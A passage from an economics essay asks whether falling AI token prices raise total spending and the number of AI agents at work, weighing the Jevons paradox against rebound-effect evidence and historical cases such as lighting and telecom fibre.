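# Do falling token prices put more AI agents to work? The Jevons paradox and the spread of AI through the economy

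## What the Jevons paradox claims and how AI work is priced

The Jevons paradox occurs when people learn to use a resource more efficiently and, as a result, use more of it in total. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better steam engines would speed up Britain's consumption of coal. Many economists, investors and AI companies now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. Companies sell the use of AI models by the token, a fragment of text that is often only part of a word. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a single token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023. Spending on large language models (the kind that read and write text) had doubled since late 2025, according to the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called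 this the Jevons paradox in action and said that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more AI agents. An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and carries out a task of several steps, using tools and checking results, with little human direction.

Slok's remark makes one claim about spending and another about agents, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. If each fall in price puts many more agents to work, token prices will largely determine how fast AI takes over tasks and uses electricity. If not, cheaper tokens may simply mean smaller bills. The question already matters for tax policy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) responds to the objection that a token tax would keep AI from spreading through the economy by arguing that governments could delay the tax until AI brings transformative growth.

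### Jevons on coal

Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would increase total consumption. Many people expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make up for Britain's eventual coal shortage, but he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use with lower consumption. The coal that an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average tons each one burns. A blast furnace that needs less coal per ton of iron earns more profit. The profit attracts capital, iron gets cheaper, and customers buy more of it. Eventually the number of furnaces grows enough to outweigh the drop in coal burnt by each, so total coal use rises.

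Jevons's main example was Scottish iron. Coal used per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds while the industry's total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. Other developments, above all the railways, also raised demand for iron in those decades. The figures do not separate their effect from that of cheaper smelting, so they illustrate the argument rather than prove it.

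Efficiency gains can also make a machine affordable for new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted most of its heat, and nobody could afford to run it. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". The engineer James Brindley judged that its successor, Thomas Newcomen's engine, could not spread either while horses and wind were cheaper. Then John Smeaton nearly doubled the engine's efficiency, James Watt more than doubled it again, and steam power became profitable for uses where it had not been before. Jevons expected the same of the steam plough, which in the 1860s still cost about as much to run as a team of horses.

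Jevons did not extend his claim to household fires. He thought coal saved at home would mostly stay in the ground for future generations, since a warmer room does not create a growing market as cheap iron does. He also conceded that consumption might not rise within every industry. His argument was about the whole economy, in which cheap iron stimulates other trades that also burn coal.

### How often the savings disappear

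Economists mostly forgot the paradox until the 1970s. Michigan Public (2025) recounts that an oil crisis and the environmental movement then led governments to demand more efficient cars and economists to ask how much fuel the rules would save. The modern version of the idea is the rebound effect, the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels. If a more efficient engine should save 100 litres of petrol but the owner burns 30 of them on extra driving, the rebound is 30 per cent. At 100 per cent, nothing is saved. Above 100 per cent, total use rises, which is the Jevons paradox. Energy economists often call this "backfire".

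The extra use can arise in several ways. Drivers of an efficient car drive further (direct rebound). They spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make (indirect rebound). And if many people buy such cars, demand for petrol drops, its price falls, and others burn more of it (macroeconomic rebound). *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies that tried to estimate the total rebound. Rebound averaged 58 per cent in the 21 studies that simulated a whole economy with adjusting prices, and 71 per cent in the 12 that used other methods. A shorter article, *Why 'rebound effects' may cut energy savings in half* (Brockway and Sorrell, 2021), reports that six of the 33 studies found rebound of 100 per cent or more.

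Some of the high results can be explained. One model of Scotland gave a rebound of more than 130 per cent, while a model of the whole United Kingdom gave about 30 per cent. Most of the gap comes from electricity exports. Scotland sells a lot of power to England and Wales, so it can easily sell more when its power gets cheaper, while the UK as a whole exports little. Other results are hard to believe, such as a set of national estimates that ran from minus 2,716 per cent for Brazil to 636 per cent for Indonesia.

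Economists still disagree about how seriously to take backfire. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner found little support for it in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, and *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect* gives about 60 per cent as a plausible upper bound on total rebound. But *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?* (Berner, Bruns and colleagues, 2021) estimated rebound of 78 to 101 per cent after two years in France, Germany, Italy, the UK and the US. *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a review of industrial studies for the British energy ministry, DESNZ, reports estimates from 1 per cent to over 200 per cent and finds that the choice of method explains more of the variation than any other factor. Estimates also depend on the time span. *The rebound effect in road transport*, which pools 76 studies, found that direct rebound averages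 12 per cent in the short run and 32 per cent in the long run.

So rebound above 100 per cent is uncommon in energy, though it is not unusual for rebound to erode half the saving or more. It is uncertain how far this applies to tokens. Most of the transport and household studies deal with mature uses; people with an efficient car drive somewhat further but find few new uses for it. Jevons was writing about the steam engine before most of its uses had been found. Brockway and colleagues add that the simulations assume only a gain in energy efficiency, and that rebound could be larger where a technology also makes labour and capital more productive. Steam power did so, and AI models have also improved while getting cheaper.

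### How sellers charge for AI work

A company that builds software on an AI model usually reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and pays a price per million tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of token that sellers meter, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. Input tokens are the text the customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model writes in reply. Reasoning tokens are the working that some models write out before they answer. Cached tokens are input that the seller processed for an earlier request and kept.

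Token prices differ because some tokens take more computing than others. A model processes a prompt in one pass but generates its reply one token at a time, so output costs more. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the median output price was three times the input price. Reasoning tokens, which need extra computing and memory, are the most expensive on their scale. Cached tokens are the cheapest because the seller skips most of the work, and *The Harness Effect* (2026) gives their price as roughly a tenth of the normal input rate. During 2025, customers on OpenRouter paid on average about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The most capable models cost far more. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, according to the investor's blog post *There's not enough AI*.

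Ordinary users rarely see these prices because they buy subscriptions with usage limits. Anthropic's paid plans cost from $20 to $200 a month when the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) published *How should AI be priced?* (2026). An extra question within the limit costs subscribers nothing, so they benefit from a fall in token prices, if at all, through a higher limit.

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because an agent calls its model many times during a task, and the model keeps no memory between calls. The surrounding software, called a harness, therefore resends the full record of instructions, tool descriptions and everything that has happened so far with each call. An agent might start with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and add 1,000 to the record at every step, half from its own output and half from tool results. Over 20 calls, the model processes 290,000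 input tokens, although the record is only 24,000 tokens long by the last call. Over 40 calls, it processes 980,000, more than three times as many input tokens for twice as many calls.

Caching lowers the cost of the 20-call task. At $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, the task costs 32 cents if the customer pays full price for all the input, and about 8 cents if repeated input costs a tenth as much. The blended price, meaning total spending divided by total tokens, falls by about three quarters, even though the token count and list prices stay the same.

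Anthropic has reported that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several cooperating agents about fifteen times as many. These multiples depend on how the systems are engineered. *The Harness Effect* reports that redesigning the harness, while keeping the same models and prompts, cut tokens per task by 38 per cent.

### When a price cut raises spending

Whether total spending rises after a price cut depends on one number, the price elasticity of demand. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises for each one per cent fall in price, written here as a positive number, e. Suppose e is the same at every price. Then the quantity of tokens Q varies with the price p as

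Q = A × p⁻ᵉ

where A stands for everything other than price that affects demand, such as how good the models are and how many firms know how to use them. Spending S is price times quantity:

S = p × Q = A × p¹⁻ᵉ

When the price falls, spending falls if e is below 1, because the exponent 1 − e is positive, and rises if e is above 1, because the exponent is negative. If e is exactly 1, spending doesn't change. An 80 per cent price cut leaves p at a fifth of its old level, so the quantity of tokens is multiplied by 5^e.

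| Elasticity (e) | Tokens after an 80% price cut | Spending after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as many | 0.45 of the old level |
| 1 | 5 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as many | 2.2 times the old level |

Token use rises in every row. Growth in tokens, however spectacular, therefore cannot show by itself that e is above 1.

Growth in spending cannot settle the size of e either, because A changes too. Suppose the price falls by 90 per cent and spending doubles, so that customers buy twenty times as many tokens. If the price cut caused the whole increase, e is about 1.3. If better models would have quadrupled use at the old price, the cut accounts for only a fivefold rise, and e is about 0.7. In that case the price cut alone would have halved spending. Even this calculation isn't possible with Fortune's figures, because the price fall dates from 2023 and the doubling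 of spending from late 2025.

The formula also assumes that elasticity is the same at every price, but the example of Jevons's engines suggests otherwise. Demand may barely respond to price cuts until some large class of work becomes cheaper to do the new way than the old way, and then respond a great deal.

### Tokens, spending, computing power and agents

Writers on AI and the Jevons paradox slide between four quantities that need not move together: the number of tokens, the money that customers spend on them, the computing power that produces them, and the number of agents at work. Even careful work shows the slippage. Demirer and colleagues introduce the paradox as a case in which lower prices raise the quantity demanded, a condition that nearly every product meets. Later they describe it as a rise in total computing and energy use, and their formal condition is a rise in total spending.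 (Their own estimates of e, which came out just above 1 for sellers of the same model, belong with the evidence on demand.)

In the coal analogy, computing power (chips and the electricity they draw) corresponds to coal, and tokens correspond to the useful work, such as water pumped from a mine. A better engine would be expected to pump more water, and the paradox arises only if the mine also burns more coal. The strict version of the claim for AI is therefore about computing power. Spending can stand in for computing power if, as Demirer and colleagues assume, competition keeps the price of a token equal to the cost of producing it. If efficiency then lowers the cost of a token by 1 per cent, customers buy e per cent more tokens, where e is the elasticity of demand, and total computing changes by e − 1 per cent. The rebound equals the elasticity, so total computing rises only when the elasticity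 is above 1, which is a rebound of more than 100 per cent.

Token prices affect the number of agents at work only indirectly. As in Jevons's own arithmetic, the tokens that agents use equal the number of agents multiplied by the tokens each one uses. In the first row of the table, e is 0.5 and spending drops by more than half. If each agent uses as many tokens as before, there are now 2.2 times as many agents. Falling revenue from tokens therefore doesn't rule out the spread of agents.

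It is also easy to mistake higher token use and spending for more agents at work. In the last row, customers buy 11.2 times as many tokens and spend 2.2 times as much, but the number of agents might not have changed if each one now uses 11.2 times as many tokens. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a reason this could happen. In its model, a developer chooses how elaborate a system to build, including how long the model reasons, how many tools it calls, and how much context it carries. A more elaborate system gives better results, with diminishing returns, and uses more tokens for each unit of output. The developer adds complexity until the next improvement is worth less than the extra tokens cost. When tokens get cheaper, the developer adds more complexity, and the same work uses more tokens.

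Cheaper tokens can also bring in work that nobody gave to an AI before, the modern counterpart of the steam plough. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as workloads crossing a participation threshold. A total of tokens or dollars combines both responses. Separating them requires data on tokens per task or a direct count of agents, and even a count would not show whether the new agents are in new firms or in firms that already had many.

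### Price cuts from efficiency and from margins

Token prices can fall because sellers need less computing to produce each token, thanks to better chips, smaller models or more efficient software. They can also fall because sellers accept a lower profit, or a loss, to win customers. Buyers who see only the price will respond the same way in both cases. Jevons knew this, and *The Coal Question* lists lower taxes and lower rates of profit among the parallel cases in which lower prices enlarge a trade. But his paradox about coal depends on using less coal for the same work. A cut in profit margin saves no computing, so there is no saving for extra use to cancel.

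A made-up seller shows how much this matters. It charges $10 per million tokens, which cost it $1.50 to produce. It then cuts the price to $2, and e is 0.5, so customers buy 2.2 times as many tokens. If the cut came from a fivefold gain in efficiency, the computing used falls to 0.45 of its old level. If it came out of the margin, the computing used rises 2.2 times, because each token still takes the same amount. Price, tokens and spending are the same in both cases, but electricity use falls in the first and rises in the second. The seller that cut its margin also loses more than half its revenue while its costs more than double. It can lower the price by only another quarter before selling at a loss, whereas engineers may go on finding efficiencies for years. Margin cuts can also be reversed when investors lose patience.

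Competition seems to explain some of the historical fall in token prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a statistical study of these prices, places a break in May 2024 and interprets it as a shift from cuts driven by technology to cuts driven by competition. It names as catalysts the price war around the Chinese company DeepSeek and OpenAI's launch of its small model GPT-4o mini. The study also finds that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years in the middle class, both faster than the two years of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for chips. Prices in the top class did not beat that pace. The timing of the break doesn't show whether later cuts came from lower margins or greater efficiency, because competition can force sellers to pass on earlier efficiency gains that they had been keeping as profit.

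TSE's researchers also see signs of thin margins in API prices, because they would expect sellers who put adoption ahead of short-term profit to charge per token, with no fixed fee or volume discount. Prices for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and host, should be a better guide to cost, since competition between hosts pushes prices towards it. But Demirer and colleagues found that hosts charge widely different prices for the same open-weight model, so some are selling well above cost or others below it. The price war of 2026 makes it hard to infer cost from price on a larger scale.

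## The view that cheaper tokens multiply AI agents

People who expect cheaper tokens to put many more agents to work base this on how customers respond to a lower price, whatever its cause. According to Slok's *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (2026), companies respond by running more agents, automating more workflows and generating more code. Sarah Friar made the argument more generally in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026): "When the cost of useful intelligence falls, more work becomes worth doing."

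### Who makes the case, and what they stand to gain

Most people who make this argument would profit if it were true. Slok's interest is the least direct, since Apollo manages investments and does not sell tokens. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, backs AI start-ups. Its *Jevons or Bust*, published late in 2025, used OpenRouter data to show that the price per million tokens had fallen to about a third of its February level while customers used five times as many tokens, which implies that spending rose by about two-thirds. The firm's answer to whether price had been holding demand back was "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell". A later version of the chart, reposted by Coinlive, showed the price falling from about 90 to 50 cents and usage almost doubling, so spending rose by only about a tenth.

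a16z also explained why the answer matters to investors. American shale drillers spent heavily on wells that paid well at first, but cash from a typical site began to stagnate by the third year, and many projects failed. AI chips also cost a lot upfront and lose value fast. The firm argued that the Jevons paradox makes the AI boom different from the shale boom.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has an even larger stake in future demand. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* reports that the company had raised $122 billion in 2026, much of it for computing infrastructure. In June, Brockman predicted that there was "not going to be enough compute in the world" to meet demand. He estimated that 10 to 20 million people used agents, compared with about a billion who used ChatGPT. If all of ChatGPT's users adopted agents, the number of agent users would be 50 to 100 times larger,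 before counting heavier use by each person.

Brockman's numbers show how much room there is for growth, but not that lower prices will cause that growth. Price cuts do reach subscribers through their usage limits. When OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models in July, it also reduced how much work with those models counts against paid plans (OpenAI, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Subscribers could then give agents more work for the same monthly fee.

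OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a bolder extrapolation. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that the company's heaviest user six and a half years ago used 100,000 tokens a month, which is now the worldwide average per person. Today's heaviest user uses about 100 billion. If the average caught up again, each person would use 100 billion tokens a month. Fortune (2026) reported in September that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens, according to the spending platform Ramp. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $68,000 a month, so Altman's extrapolation depends on another enormous fall in price.

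Companies that sell computing power point to full order books. *There's not enough AI* quotes Amazon's Andy Jassy calling the demand already in place for 2028 "striking" and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying that cloud chips had sold out. When investors feared that DeepSeek's efficient model would reduce demand for chips and cloud services, Microsoft's Satya Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again," as quoted in Blockworks' *What crypto investors can learn from Jevons paradox*.

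A sold-out product shows that demand exceeds supply at the current price, but not how demand would change if the price fell. A shortage does affect the rebound, though. If every chip is busy and customers are waiting, the next customer in the queue takes any computing that an efficiency gain frees. No chips go idle, so the rebound is at least 100 per cent until the queue clears.

### Tasks that become worth the cost

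The main argument is that a firm gives a task to an agent if the result is worth more than it costs, so each price cut adds tasks that weren't worth doing before. Jevons's steam plough likewise needed a fall in cost before it was worth using. The effect on spending depends on how many tasks there are at each level of value.

Suppose a firm has 10 tasks worth $100 each, 100 worth $10, 1,000 worth $1 and 10,000 worth 10 cents. An agent can do any of them for the same cost, and the firm uses an agent whenever a task is worth at least that much. When a task costs $100 to run, the firm runs 10 and spends $1,000. When the cost falls to $10, it runs 110 and spends $1,100. At 10 cents, it runs 11,110 and spends $1,111. The price has fallen by 99.9 per cent and the firm runs more than a thousand times as many tasks, but its bill has risen by only 11 per cent.

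The result depends on how fast the number of tasks grows from one level to the next. The table keeps the 10 tasks worth $100 and varies the number at each lower level.

| Cost of a task | Each level has 3 times as many tasks | Each level has 10 times as many | Each level has 20 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 tasks, $1,000 | 10 tasks, $1,000 | 10 tasks, $1,000 |
| $10 | 40 tasks, $400 | 110 tasks, $1,100 | 210 tasks, $2,100 |
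| $1 | 130 tasks, $130 | 1,110 tasks, $1,110 | 4,210 tasks, $4,210 |
| $0.10 | 400 tasks, $40 | 11,110 tasks, $1,111 | 84,210 tasks, $8,421 |

These columns correspond to elasticities of about 0.5, 1 and 1.3. Even in the column where spending falls from $1,000 to $40, the firm hands over 40 times as many tasks.

The argument therefore depends on how many low-value tasks exist. Its supporters give examples of such tasks, though a count would be more useful. Aaron Levie, who runs the document-management company Box, expects most future tokens to be used for work that nobody does today, such as software projects, contract reviews and marketing campaigns that firms would otherwise not have undertaken (quoted in Willison, 2025). Box would gain if agents worked through its customers' documents. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives the example of reading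 every scientific paper on a topic. OpenAI suggests classifying customer conversations and analysing documents in bulk. Its announcement quotes the head of AI at Replit, a coding platform, as saying that OpenAI's cheapest model was "unlocking use cases" Replit had not expected to build for a long time.

These examples are plausible, but the lower levels could be smaller than they look, because tasks of the same kind can lose value as firms do more of them. The thousandth paper on a topic usually adds less than the tenth, and marketing campaigns compete for the same customers. Some tasks also create more work for agents, though, as when new software needs testing and maintenance.

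The other difficulty is that tokens are only part of what a task costs. *The Headless Firm* (2026) defines the cost of letting an agent act alone as the cost of computing plus the expected cost of its mistakes. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of making a $5 mistake, the expected loss is 10 cents, which equals the entire value of a task on the bottom level, even if tokens are free. Similarly, if someone spends a dollar's worth of time reviewing each result, the 10,000 tasks worth 10 cents each will never be worth giving to agents, however cheap tokens become.

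### More tokens for each task

Cheaper tokens also change how firms carry out the tasks they already give to AI. A firm can let the model reason for longer, have it check its own work, or set several agents on the same problem and keep the best answer. In the last case, the firm runs more agents without giving AI any new work.

Suppose a task is worth $10 and an agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The firm can pay for several independent attempts at once and use a reliable test to find a correct one, if there is one. One attempt is worth $6 on average. A second raises the chance of at least one success to 84 per cent and so adds $2.40. A third adds 96 cents, a fourth 38 cents, a fifth 15 cents and a sixth 6 cents. If the cost of an attempt drops from $1 to 10 cents, the firm therefore pays for five attempts instead of two.

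So a 90 per cent price cut leads to extra attempts that multiply tokens per task by 2.5, but the cost of the task still falls from $2 to 50 cents. Extra attempts help less if the agents tend to fail in the same way, because a second attempt then often repeats the first one's mistake.

There is some sign of this behaviour. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that people who used very cheap models sent longer contexts and ran more iterations, but it concluded that demand was inelastic overall.

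In theory, the response could be larger. As described earlier, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model a developer who builds a more elaborate system as tokens get cheaper. They split the elasticity of demand into growth in output and growth in tokens per unit of output. If a 1 per cent price cut brings 0.7 per cent more work and 0.4 per cent more tokens for each piece of work, token use rises by about 1.1 per cent, so spending goes up, although neither response alone would have raised it. They call this a "structural Jevons paradox" because developers redesign their systems as well as running more of the old ones.

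Zhang and Zhang prove that spending on tokens rises if developers respond strongly enough to a price cut. Their simulation can't show whether real developers do, because it uses the same assumptions as the proof. In their model, extra complexity always brings some gain, though a diminishing one. If the price of the finished service is fixed, developers therefore keep adding complexity as tokens become very cheap, until the token bill settles at a constant share of that price. From then on, tokens per unit of output rise by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent cut in the token price, and any growth in output raises total spending.

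The retry example gives a weaker response because an agent can't succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. Some real work has a similar limit. An agent can settle a customer's refund request only once, so extra tokens add little after the answer is right. Other work, such as a security audit or a search for new drugs, can always go deeper. The case for rising spending is therefore stronger if a large share of AI work is open-ended.

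### Products built around cheap calls

For some uses, developers must rebuild a product on the assumption that model calls cost almost nothing. OpenAI describes a coding workflow in which Sol, its most capable GPT-5.6 model, resolves the uncertain points and writes a plan, and Luna, the cheapest, writes the code, runs the tests and evaluates the results. Levie expects companies to adopt a similar division, with expensive models managing and reviewing the work of cheaper ones. A lower price for the cheap model would then raise demand for the expensive one, because more routine work means more plans to write and results to review.

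A company can send more requests to its existing chatbot on the day of a price cut, but it may need months to build a product that sends requests all day without a user prompting it. Early responses to a price cut could therefore understate the eventual one, as they do in road transport, where direct rebound more than doubles in the long run. Zhang and Zhang predict sudden jumps, in which developers switch from single prompts to agents once prices fall below a critical level. Their equations don't produce such jumps, because the best level of complexity changes smoothly with price. Jumps would require another assumption, such as a fixed cost of rebuilding the product.

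Better design can also reduce token use. Friar reports that OpenAI changed how Sol retained its reasoning and managed its context on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. Improvements like this lower the cost of a task even if token prices stay the same, which may bring in more tasks. But a developer who responds to cheaper tokens by redesigning a product will not always use more of them.

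### Better models or lower prices

One objection is that companies use more tokens because the models have improved, and would have done so without price cuts. Brockman himself gives some evidence for this in his account of plugins, which OpenAI released in 2023 to connect ChatGPT to outside services. He says in the interview transcript *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that they failed "because the models weren't ready". A model could handle only about three connections before it began to forget things, and cheaper tokens would not have fixed that.

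Business spending also supports this view. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a finding by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450 per cent. Bain's analysts attributed the growth partly to companies upgrading to better models instead of keeping the old ones and saving money. In *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), the venture capital firm Wing notes that the big price falls never apply to the newest models, and that businesses buy those anyway. Open-source models lost share of business workloads even though they cost far less.

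Supporters of the Jevons argument reply that better models and lower prices arrive together. The summer of 2026 shows what they mean. In the timeline that Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, compiled, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, Anthropic released new models on 30 June and 24 July, and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent on 30 July. One can also cause the other. Friar says that Sol helped to optimise the software that serves OpenAI's models, which reduced serving costs by 20 per cent. (Competition played a part as well, since Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices.)

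For many buyers, the distinction hardly matters. OpenAI says that Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6 per cent of the cost per task. A firm whose work needed one of those models has, in effect, received a price cut of roughly 94 per cent, so the threshold argument applies directly.

The reply is weaker for work that no model could do a year ago at any price. If a new ability counts as a price cut, every increase in AI use becomes evidence for Jevons, and nothing could count against the claim. If models stopped improving while tokens kept getting cheaper, agents would go on multiplying according to the Jevons argument, but according to the objection, growth would fade once firms had automated what current models do well. A cut like Luna's helps to tell the two explanations apart, because OpenAI lowered the price of a model that was already on sale.

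## The view that usage grows while spending stalls

Many investors and financial journalists accept that cheaper tokens lead to far more usage but doubt that total spending will rise. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, an Axios report from late November, grants that Jevons was right about usage but adds that Wall Street cares about AI dollars, not AI tokens. The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes token spending as "flatlining". Philipp Dubach (2026) makes the most detailed case for this view in *Jevons Paradox in AI*. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, is undecided.

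None of them predicts fewer agents, since a firm can run more agents after a price cut and still pay less. But if token sales don't bring in enough money to pay for the data centres the agents run on, construction may slow.

### Why a lower price might not bring in more money

Dubach compares the growth in token volume with the fall in prices, since revenue stays flat if the two cancel out. Google's sales of tokens through its API grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its token count across all products grew 6.7-fold between May 2025 and May 2026. Over a year, the fixed-capability price (the lowest price for a given level of ability) fell five- to tenfold by one estimate, and the cost of a task at fixed performance fell thirteenfold by another. Dubach concludes that volume is growing about as fast as prices are falling.

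The comparison is weak, as Dubach partly admits, because Google's customers do not all buy the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The average price customers pay has fallen much less. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Silicon Data's index fell by 54 per cent between late May and October 2026. If Google's average price had halved over the year, a 4.6-fold rise in tokens would have more than doubled its revenue.

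Demirer and colleagues' estimate of the elasticity, just above 1, supports Dubach better. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut would raise spending by only about 26 per cent.

Budgets are one reason the response might be close to 1. Dubach imagines a bank whose head of operations has $2 million to spend on AI contract review when tokens fall to a tenth of their old price. The same money now pays for ten times as much reviewing. To spend more, the head of operations would have to persuade the finance chief that a cheaper product deserves a bigger budget. Fixed budgets explain a bill that stays flat for a year or so better than one that stays flat permanently. At the next budget round, the bank could give the project more money because it worked, or less because it became cheaper.

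Cheap models have also become good enough for much of the work. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, told Phillips that a company no longer needs to spend much to get a return, and that the companies using AI most are slowing their spending fastest. Many of them now use routing, which sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Suppose a firm uses 100 million tokens a month at $5 per million, then moves 80 million of them to a model that costs 50 cents per million. Its monthly bill falls from $500 to $140, and it would have to give AI 3.6 times as much work to spend $500 again.

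Agents lower the average price further because so much of their input is cached text. OpenRouter's Chris Clark told Phillips this was one cause of the fall in prices. Sellers can't easily keep prices up, since customers readily leave. Kharazian has seen billions of dollars of business spending move from one provider to another within a month of a new model's release.

Routing and caching can hold spending down while firms are learning to use them, but each provides only a one-time saving. Once a firm sends all its routine work to cheap models, its bill grows with its workload again. The slowdown among the heaviest users could therefore be temporary, or it could spread as other firms copy them, and Kharazian's observation is consistent with both.

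Kedrosky goes further and says that the price elasticity of demand is falling "ever closer to zero". Flat spending doesn't support that claim, because it implies an elasticity of about 1 when prices drop. At an elasticity of zero, spending would fall as fast as prices. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, which is still above 1.

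### What happened when other technologies became cheap

Tunguz asks whether AI will follow light bulbs, where mass production cut costs so far that spending stayed a flat share of the economy, or copper, where total dollars grew. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) gives British prices and quantities for lighting from tallow candles to electric bulbs. The table shows spending per person, calculated by multiplying those prices by those quantities, in pounds at their 2000 value. It leaves out the cost of lamps.

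| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

(A lumen-hour measures an amount of light. A 60-watt incandescent bulb gives off about 700 of them in an hour.)

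Lighting therefore followed first one of Tunguz's paths and then the other. In the nineteenth century the price fell 32-fold and spending per person rose about sevenfold. In the twentieth the price fell 100-fold and spending per person halved. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and has been below 1 since about 1900. They caution that the estimates may partly be artefacts of their method, but the raw figures show the same shift. Incomes were also rising, so falling prices did not cause all the growth.

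They attribute the turn to changes in what people used light for. At first, lighting only let people finish their chores after dark. Gas reached the middle classes from the 1840s and kerosene reached poorer homes from the 1860s. With enough light, people could work, study and socialise at night. Once those activities had become ordinary, cheaper light added little. By the same reasoning, spending on tokens would stall when people run out of important new uses, however far the price falls.

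*The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) pooled data from several countries over three centuries and instead found an elasticity of about 1 throughout, which keeps spending on light a constant share of GDP. Fouquet and Pearson reply that one value is unlikely to hold through such different stages of development. Even if the average is right, spending grew quickly for a century of that period, and lenders who finance data centres need their money back long before a 300-year average applies.

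Copper's history shows that demand for a useful material can grow for a long time, but not how buyers respond to a price collapse. Tunguz groups copper with oil as a commodity whose consumption and spending grew at about the same rate, so its price can't have changed much.

Transistors are a better example for optimists. The price of a transistor has fallen almost without pause since the 1960s, yet chip makers' revenue has grown enormously because cheap chips made personal computers and then smartphones possible. Cloud computing also grew in volume and revenue in the 2010s while Amazon, Microsoft and Google repeatedly cut prices. Part of that revenue replaced firms' spending on their own servers, so the growth in cloud revenue overstates the growth in total spending on computing. Neither history gives a usable elasticity, because the products improved as they got cheaper.

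Optical fibre is the example that worries lenders most. *A Taxonomy of Communications Demand*, by Lanning, O'Donnell and Neuman, proposed forecasting demand for bandwidth from its price elasticity, because steep price falls would bring in applications that nobody could foresee. This was much like today's Jevons argument. Demand did grow, but supply grew much faster. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who measured internet traffic, reported in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that American long-distance capacity grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies laid five times as many miles of fibre, and new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data.

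Traffic nearly doubled every year, according to *Internet Traffic Growth*, or grew about 16-fold over the same four years. Beckert wrote in *Bandwidth price collapse* that many providers were selling wholesale capacity for 99 per cent less than when they had built their networks two or three years earlier. At that rate of growth, traffic would have increased four- to eightfold in that time. If providers had charged the wholesale price for all of it, revenue would have fallen to between 4 and 8 per cent of its earlier level.

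Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) explain in *Growth of the Internet* that the crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. The 2002 slides *Traffic Growth and Network Spending* sum up the position in words Dubach or Kedrosky might use today: "The Internet is growing vigorously, but spending isn't". Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) add in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that regulatory changes also drove the boom and bust, so falling prices were not the only cause.

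Users benefited from the telecom bust. Internet traffic kept growing at nearly the same rate afterwards, over fibre so plentiful that Odlyzko suggested treating it as free. An AI bust might also let agents run on cheap computing for a while. But unused fibre costs little to keep and lasts for decades, whereas AI chips use a lot of power and lose most of their value within a few years.

### Whether token revenue can repay the data centres

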